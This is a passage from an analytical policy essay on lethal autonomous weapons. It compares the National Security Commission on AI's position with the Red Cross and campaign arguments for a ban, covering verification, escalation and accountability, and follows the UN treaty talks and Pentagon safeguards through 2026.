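The commission largely shared his fear that the weapons would spread. NSCAI wrote that AI algorithms are hard to contain because developers publish so many of them, and that makeshift weapons built from commercial parts would be especially hard to control. It relied on intelligence sharing and police work to keep those from terrorists. For more sophisticated weapons it wanted built-in locks against unauthorised users, although it admitted in an endnote that nobody knew whether AI had a safety device comparable to the locks on nuclear weapons. A treaty would not stop a terrorist with a hobby drone either, but it could reduce the number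 of factory-made weapons that armies might sell or lose, and the campaign expected an absolute prohibition to stigmatise them.

The commission relied on its first judgment to answer the objection about lawbreaking, that well-tested weapons can comply with humanitarian law under a human commander. This does not answer Sharkey's prediction about what will happen once many armed forces, including careless ones, have the weapons. The commission itself warned that nobody could assume other countries would design their weapons to obey the law. It concluded that the United States should set standards and lead by example, rather than that states should prohibit the weapons, as Sharkey did.

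Some lawyers think that critics compare the machines with an ideal rather than with real soldiers. *Beyond the Ban* divides the legal debate into "techno-pessimists", who think autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with humanitarian law, and "techno-optimists", who think the weapons will comply and could make war less violent. It then compares the weapons with human soldiers. That is a fair standard for judging the weapons' accuracy, and Work's hypothesis uses it too, but it leaves open who would use them and how.

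### Not knowing the target

*Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict*, published in Just Security on 26 March 2021, argues for the Red Cross's position. It develops the objection that someone who launches an autonomous weapon knows what kind of thing it will attack, but not which one, when or exactly where. It adds that with machine learning even the developers may be unable to explain how the weapon recognises its targets, so its users cannot easily tell when it will fail.

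The ICRC concludes that, because commanders cannot know which strike will occur, the law requires them to satisfy themselves beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They can do this for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but it is far harder for a weapon used over a town. A lorry carrying shells may look just like one carrying flour, and a fighter can surrender or fall wounded moments before the weapon strikes.

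A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the search matters. Suppose civilian vehicles that the weapon would mistake for targets enter the search area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*T*/10), which is about 5 per cent for half an hour and 91 per cent for a full day, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

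A defender can say that this kind of uncertainty is not new, because artillery crews often do not know who is standing where their shells will land. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related argument that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the law. The principle of distinction forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks directed at civilians, but it does not require certainty. Still, an artillery crew chooses when and where to strike, and an autonomous weapon takes away part of that choice.

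The commission's best answer was to design weapons for long missions so that, at certain points, a person must review the weapon's status and authorise its next actions before it can continue. In the example above, a check every half hour would remove much of the danger if the person could see what had changed. But the commission wanted such checks only "when feasible and deemed necessary", which leaves the decision to the armed force using the weapon, whereas the Red Cross would put the limits into law.

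### Proportionality and blame

The campaign also argues that only people can judge whether an attack is proportionate. An attack's military value and its likely harm to civilians can both change within minutes. An otherwise lawful strike on a tank may become unlawful if a crowded bus pulls up beside it. The campaign further argues that without human control, nobody can fairly be blamed for a war crime.

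The commission agreed that the moral weighing belongs to a human commander, and thought that engineers could design weapons to carry out the commander's judgment. For instance, a commander could set a weapon to abort if it detects anyone within a certain distance of the tank it is targeting. The weapon needs no moral understanding to follow a cautious rule like this, but it does need sensors that can detect people. The rule answers the objection reasonably well for a short attack on a known target, but on a long mission the commander's judgment may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

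Van Goozen described what philosophers call the responsibility gap. A weapon may be too autonomous for its user to be liable for what it does, yet it cannot be liable itself because it has no consciousness. She thought the commission's insistence on human judgment took "some of the sting" out of this problem. In an endnote, the commission called the commander "clearly accountable" when a properly designed and tested weapon correctly carries out the commander's intent. But for the harder case, in which a weapon does something nobody intended, it said only that states must have rigorous procedures to ensure individual accountability.

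A government could close part of the gap by accepting liability for whatever its weapons do and compensating the victims. Criminal guilt is harder to assign, because a court normally has to find that someone meant to cause the harm or recklessly ignored the risk. Having a person in the chain does not always solve the problem either. Van Goozen recalled that in 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British fighter jet, although a person had to make the final decision to launch. That person had little chance to question the machine's output, which is why the campaign's idea of control includes time for deliberation.

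### Escalation at machine speed

Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, described in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) a meeting on 24 November 2020 between arms-control experts and representatives of the commission. The experts feared that commanders who rely on AI in the heat of battle could escalate too quickly, perhaps as far as nuclear use. The danger would be greater if both sides relied on AI, because the fighting could then move faster than people could understand or stop it. The three research groups had also warned of this danger, which they called "flash war". They cited a war game by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A war game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

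The commission accepted this objection more fully than any other. It wrote that AI would probably speed up warfare "across the board" and leave less time to calm a crisis. The experts had asked for human control over nuclear decisions, talks with Russia and China, and automatic "tripwires" that would block escalation until a person approved it. Klare found some form of each in the final report.

The commission did not discuss one weakness of the tripwires. They make a machine wait when waiting may seem most dangerous, so a government would hesitate to install them if it doubted that its rivals had done the same. Checking would require inspecting a rival's software, which the commission thought impossible for a ban. A tripwire could still protect the country that installs it from its own errors. Addressing Klare's concern would also require a different agreement from the campaign's, since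 a ban on weapons that target people would leave automated missile defence and battle planning largely untouched.

Van Goozen was more troubled that leaders might use force sooner if they could send machines instead of soldiers, because they would risk fewer of their own citizens' lives. She found little in the report that addressed this danger. She also doubted that a ban would prevent it, because she agreed with the commission that verifying compliance would be very difficult.

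### What critics asked for before the report was final

The commission had invited public comments, and the three research groups sent theirs on 30 September 2020. They praised its work on pandemics and agreed that the United States should try to keep its lead in AI. But they objected to a passage in the commission's 2019 interim report about an "ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding" of safe and reliable military AI. Work later made a weaker claim, asserting only a duty to pursue a hypothesis. The groups wanted the Pentagon to reward people who found faults in its systems. They also asked for a presidential order on autonomous weapons that would direct the State Department to study the consequences of possible international rules, including a ban. Chapter 4 of the final report does not propose such an order.

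The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which advises governments, wrote to Schmidt and Work about the draft. In its *Letter from CAIDP to the National Security Commission on AI*, the center welcomed their plans for cooperation among democracies but complained that the public had had too little say. It asked them to reconsider their opposition to a ban, citing support among democracies for limits and the concerns of leading AI experts. It did not answer their point about verification.

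The Red Cross also submitted its proposed limits during the consultations. The Just Security article credited the commission with recognising the risk of escalation and the need for more human control in cities. The final report adopted much of what critics had said about nuclear weapons and crises, but none of the binding limits they wanted on which targets an autonomous weapon may attack.

### Dignity

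The campaign would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people even if Work's hypothesis is true and they kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do. A machine that identifies a person by weight, heat or sound treats them as a set of measurements, and it cannot understand the value of the life it ends. The campaign calls this dehumanising to "civilian and military victims alike".

Work's argument does not answer this objection because it concerns only mistakes. By the campaign's reasoning, the weapon also wrongs an enemy soldier whom it correctly identifies and lawfully kills, so the objection would apply even if the weapon never misidentified anyone. Many people would likewise object to a court in which software alone passed death sentences, even if it condemned fewer innocent people than judges do.

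Critics writing in Just Security borrowed Work's phrase to suggest that the real moral imperative may be to rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. They cited surveys in which most people tended to agree that an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies. The surveys are evidence that the objection is widely shared, which matters politically, but not that it is correct.

A defender can reply that people also kill without regard for dignity. The soldiers in Kunar saw only four figures on a ridge, who were in fact girls cutting grass, and an artillery shell cannot consider anyone's worth. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the idea that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human, which it finds "at the heart of nearly every critique". The campaign could answer that a soldier who looks again may recognise a child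 and hold fire out of pity, whereas a machine holds fire only if it is programmed to. This difference is real, but it protects people only when someone does look again.

A stronger reply from defenders of autonomous weapons is that a civilian killed by mistake loses far more than dignity. If machines were much more accurate, a ban would lead to the deaths of people who had no say in it. But the Red Cross proposals would still allow software that advises people, so this argument holds only where waiting for a person to decide would lead to deaths. Defenders would need to show that such cases are common when the target is a person rather than a missile.

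The campaign has its own difficulty with the line between targeting people and targeting objects. It would prohibit a weapon that recognises a soldier by body heat but only regulate one that recognises a tank by its shape, even though the second also kills people without understanding that it is doing so. The campaign could reply that people can leave a tank but not their own bodies. That partly justifies the distinction, but a crew that gets no warning has little chance to leave.

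## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

Apart from the dignity objection, the two sides disagree mostly about facts: how accurate the weapons are, whether anyone could check compliance with a treaty, and how Russia, China and the United States behave.

### Do autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes?

Work expected autonomous weapons to make fewer errors than people, while his critics expected them to fail in ways nobody could foresee. There is no known adequate comparison of the weapons' error rates with people's.

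One reason is that there have been few autonomous strikes to count. A UN panel reported in March 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that the treaty talks took on new urgency after the panel's report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that even activists were still saying in November 2026 that drones had struck targets independently only in select instances.

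Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes how both sides in the Ukraine war have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and even attack. Often a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that AI guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That is a large military gain, but the hit rate does not show whether the pilot chose the right target.

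Better figures exist for AI that only recommends targets. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in drone and satellite images, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved since. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said that Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli army disputed the account, and nobody has published an error rate for lists that analysts drew up unaided.

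ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in a 2026 paper that Maven had supplied targets much faster during the US war with Iran, and that there were documented targeting errors. It gave no error rate, and doubted whether analysts had the time and ability to assess the targets the software proposed. The errors are evidence about rushed human review as much as about AI.

The long record of autonomous air defence does not fill this gap in the evidence either, because systems such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis follow fixed rules, which let engineers trace errors. Software that learns from examples can fail without warning when its surroundings change. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany.

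Even if a weapon's software were equally accurate everywhere, the share of its strikes that hit civilian vehicles would depend on how many of the vehicles in the area were military. Suppose that a weapon recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles, mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and attacks everything it classes as military. Where half the vehicles are military, about 1 per cent of its strikes hit civilian vehicles. In a town where one vehicle in a thousand is military, the share rises to more than 90 per cent.

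To settle the question, investigators would need to compare strikes by people alone, by people with software advice, and by autonomous weapons in the same kind of setting. The second arrangement matters most, because even the treaties that campaigners want would permit it. By the usual statistical standards, telling an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent would take about 2,300 strikes under each arrangement, and someone would have to establish afterwards who was hit.

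### Must a treaty be verifiable?

The commission objected that nobody could verify a ban on something that may exist only in software, and the campaign offered no detailed answer. Inspecting the code would be of limited help because the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left. If the weapon uses machine learning, its behaviour depends on a great many learned numbers, and even its designers cannot reliably predict from them what it will attack. Inspection could also help a rival find ways to deceive the weapon.

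The commission's alternative, records of operation that inspectors could authenticate, avoids some of this. NSCAI gave the idea only a sentence or two, but Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had sketched a similar scheme in 2013. A working version might run as follows:

1. A sealed device records what the sensors showed, the operator's command and the moment of attack.
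2. The device gives each entry a digital fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it. In symbols, *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably with any change in its input. Nobody can then alter one entry without changing every later fingerprint.
3. The state promptly deposits the fingerprints, which do not reveal the entries, with an international body.
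4. When another state alleges a breach, inspectors ask for the record of a particular strike and check that it matches the deposit.

Inspectors could check a random sample of strikes for human commands without seeing the targeting code. If one strike in 20 lacked a human command, a sample of 50 would include at least one such strike about 92 per cent of the time.

That figure holds only if the records are honest. A state could cheat by leaving the device out of undeclared weapons or by having a program imitate the operator. A drone that explodes on impact would have to send its record beforehand, which is hardest under jamming, when autonomy is most useful. An operator who approves everything without looking would still leave a perfect record. The scheme could therefore support a rule on how armies use declared weapons, but it could not show that a state has no autonomous weapons.

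NSCAI was also inconsistent about how much verification matters, since it thought an unverifiable pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches could still be stabilising. It called this case "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but it described what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise nobody can check is worth little.

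The disagreement comes down to whether a country gains more when it and its rival both hold back or when it cheats while its rival holds back. A promise can work without inspectors if the country gains more from mutual restraint, but probably not if it gains more from cheating. The commission's position is consistent only if cheating brings the larger gain for every kind of autonomous weapon it declined to limit, and it did not go through the weapons one by one. A larger gain from cheating is plausible for drones that hunt tanks through jamming, and less obvious for weapons that pick out individuals in a city.

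The commission also argued that a ban would put no useful political pressure on the states most likely to misuse the weapons. Yet it wanted "a strong international pressure campaign" against Russia or China if either refused the nuclear pledge. It needed to explain why pressure might work for the pledge but not for a ban.

Past arms agreements without inspections have had mixed results. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. But under the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, armies have not made such lasers a standard weapon. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was willing to make that unverifiable promise, but there is no public evidence that the promise changed any Chinese system.

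A trial could settle much of the technical argument. One team would fake human approvals on weapons fitted with recording devices, and another would try to detect the fakes. A high detection rate would remove most of the objection to rules on use, but it would not solve the problem of hidden weapons.

### Would Russia and China comply?

The commission expected any commitments from Russia or China to be empty. Russia's conduct since then fits that view better than China's does. Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and it voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

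China's position is less clear. Fortune (2021) listed it among the countries in favour of a ban, but in 2018 China had asked only for a ban on use, not on development. Its definition of autonomous weapons that year covered only those that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would lose little by giving it up. China abstained on the 2023 resolution. In early 2026 it joined Russia, the United States and Israel in refusing to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

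That November, however, the Guardian listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). China risked little by making this offer while Russia was blocking the talks, and the offer does not show what limits China would accept.

### The treaty talks since 2021

The talks take place under the UN weapons convention, which works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The December 2021 review conference ended without treaty negotiations, and Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* attributed the failure in particular to opposition from Russia and the United States.

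States then worked on a draft text, which 46 of them considered a sufficient basis for negotiation by late 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by March 2026 the draft covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. It called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", combining the Pentagon's preferred term, "judgment", with the campaign's, "control".

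In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This removes much of the commission's first reason against a treaty, the lack of a definition, though a text meant to open talks may not be precise enough for a law. But the agreed text lacks provisions on ethics and oversight that American and Russian negotiators had removed, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

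Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority for binding rules by the midpoint of the review conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the last night. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific. A plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028 became a plan for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both phrases were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

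Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia filibustered while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Still, the United States did not want binding rules either. It largely preferred to leave controls to each state, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It had also voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2025, after supporting the previous two. The commission had feared a treaty that bound the United States while Russia ignored it, but by 2026 both countries were resisting a binding treaty.

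The split among allies that the commission feared has partly happened. In October 2026, Italy, France and Germany were among 50 states that asked for a mandate to negotiate. A month later, the Guardian listed France and Germany among the states reluctant to be bound, so a state's vote for talks does not reliably show whether it would sign a treaty.

### Treaties without the great powers

The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. The treaties still led members to destroy tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade in mines almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

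The cluster treaty also had some influence on American industry. In 2016 Textron announced that it would stop producing the CBU-105, the weapon Work would later use to explain the value of autonomy. It cited falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to approve. The treaty did not bind Textron or the US government, but it had helped make the weapon difficult to sell.

War has undone part of this. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and the United States has sent Ukraine cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Recorded casualties rose above 6,000 in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Lithuania also left the cluster treaty. Swissinfo counts the departures from the mine treaty among several recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament.

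A treaty without the great powers therefore still has some value, but its members may leave when they expect to be invaded. Autonomous drones are probably harder to give up than mines, since they keep working when an enemy jams the radio. But a treaty that left anti-tank drones legal would give a frightened country less reason to leave than a complete ban on mines did. China's reply to a draft protocol that uses the agreed definition and requires reports on compliance would be better evidence of its intentions than another vote. Evidence of whether the treaty restrained countries outside it would come only after it took effect, from their exports and how they fought.

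### Are American safeguards as strong as the commission assumed?

The commission trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures, while its critics wanted binding law. The commission did not take into account how easily a defence secretary can change those procedures.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, making it somewhat more detailed. The revision kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and the review by senior officials, added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and set up a working group to advise on reviews. It still let the Deputy Secretary waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. It newly exempted from that review supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, but not against people.

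The standing of Directive 3000.09 is less certain in late 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, amid disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The AI strategy that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued in January 2026 is more important. It called for adopting AI at "wartime speed" and gave an internal body power to waive requirements that are not in statute, including Directive 3000.09. There is no public evidence that anyone has used this power to bypass the directive, but it is now easier to set aside than it was when the commission praised it.

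The Pentagon has also weakened the offices around the directive:

| Safeguard | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Independent oversight of weapons testing | In May Hegseth cut the responsible office by about half, to 46 people |
| Military legal advice | In February Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" |
| Preventing and investigating civilian harm | In March the Pentagon moved to close its policy office and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence |

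None of this proves that a particular strike was unlawful or a particular weapon is unsafe. Lawyers still advise commanders, and the armed services still test their own equipment. But the commission had cited the Pentagon's record of learning from its mistakes as a reason for confidence, and the civilian-harm offices existed to do that learning. They were also well placed to collect data to test Work's hypothesis.

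Meanwhile the Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had created a post for a manager of uncrewed systems who reports directly to the department's leadership. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, described plans for a twelfth combatant command, at the same level as those that run American operations in whole regions of the world. By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the new command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A single command might improve training and accountability, but it would also create a large organisation with an interest in fielding autonomous weapons quickly.

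ARI wants Congress to pass a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon strikes, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. A statute would be harder to set aside than a directive. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious error, such as a missile battery locking on to an airliner, but it would do little in cases like the one in Kunar, where the soldiers had longer.

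Congress already requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon published its investigations of mistaken strikes and the number of weapons it had reviewed, rejected and exempted by waiver, outsiders could judge whether the safeguards still work. Repeated rejections like that of LOCAAS would support the commission's confidence in the safeguards, while repeated waivers would be strong evidence against it.
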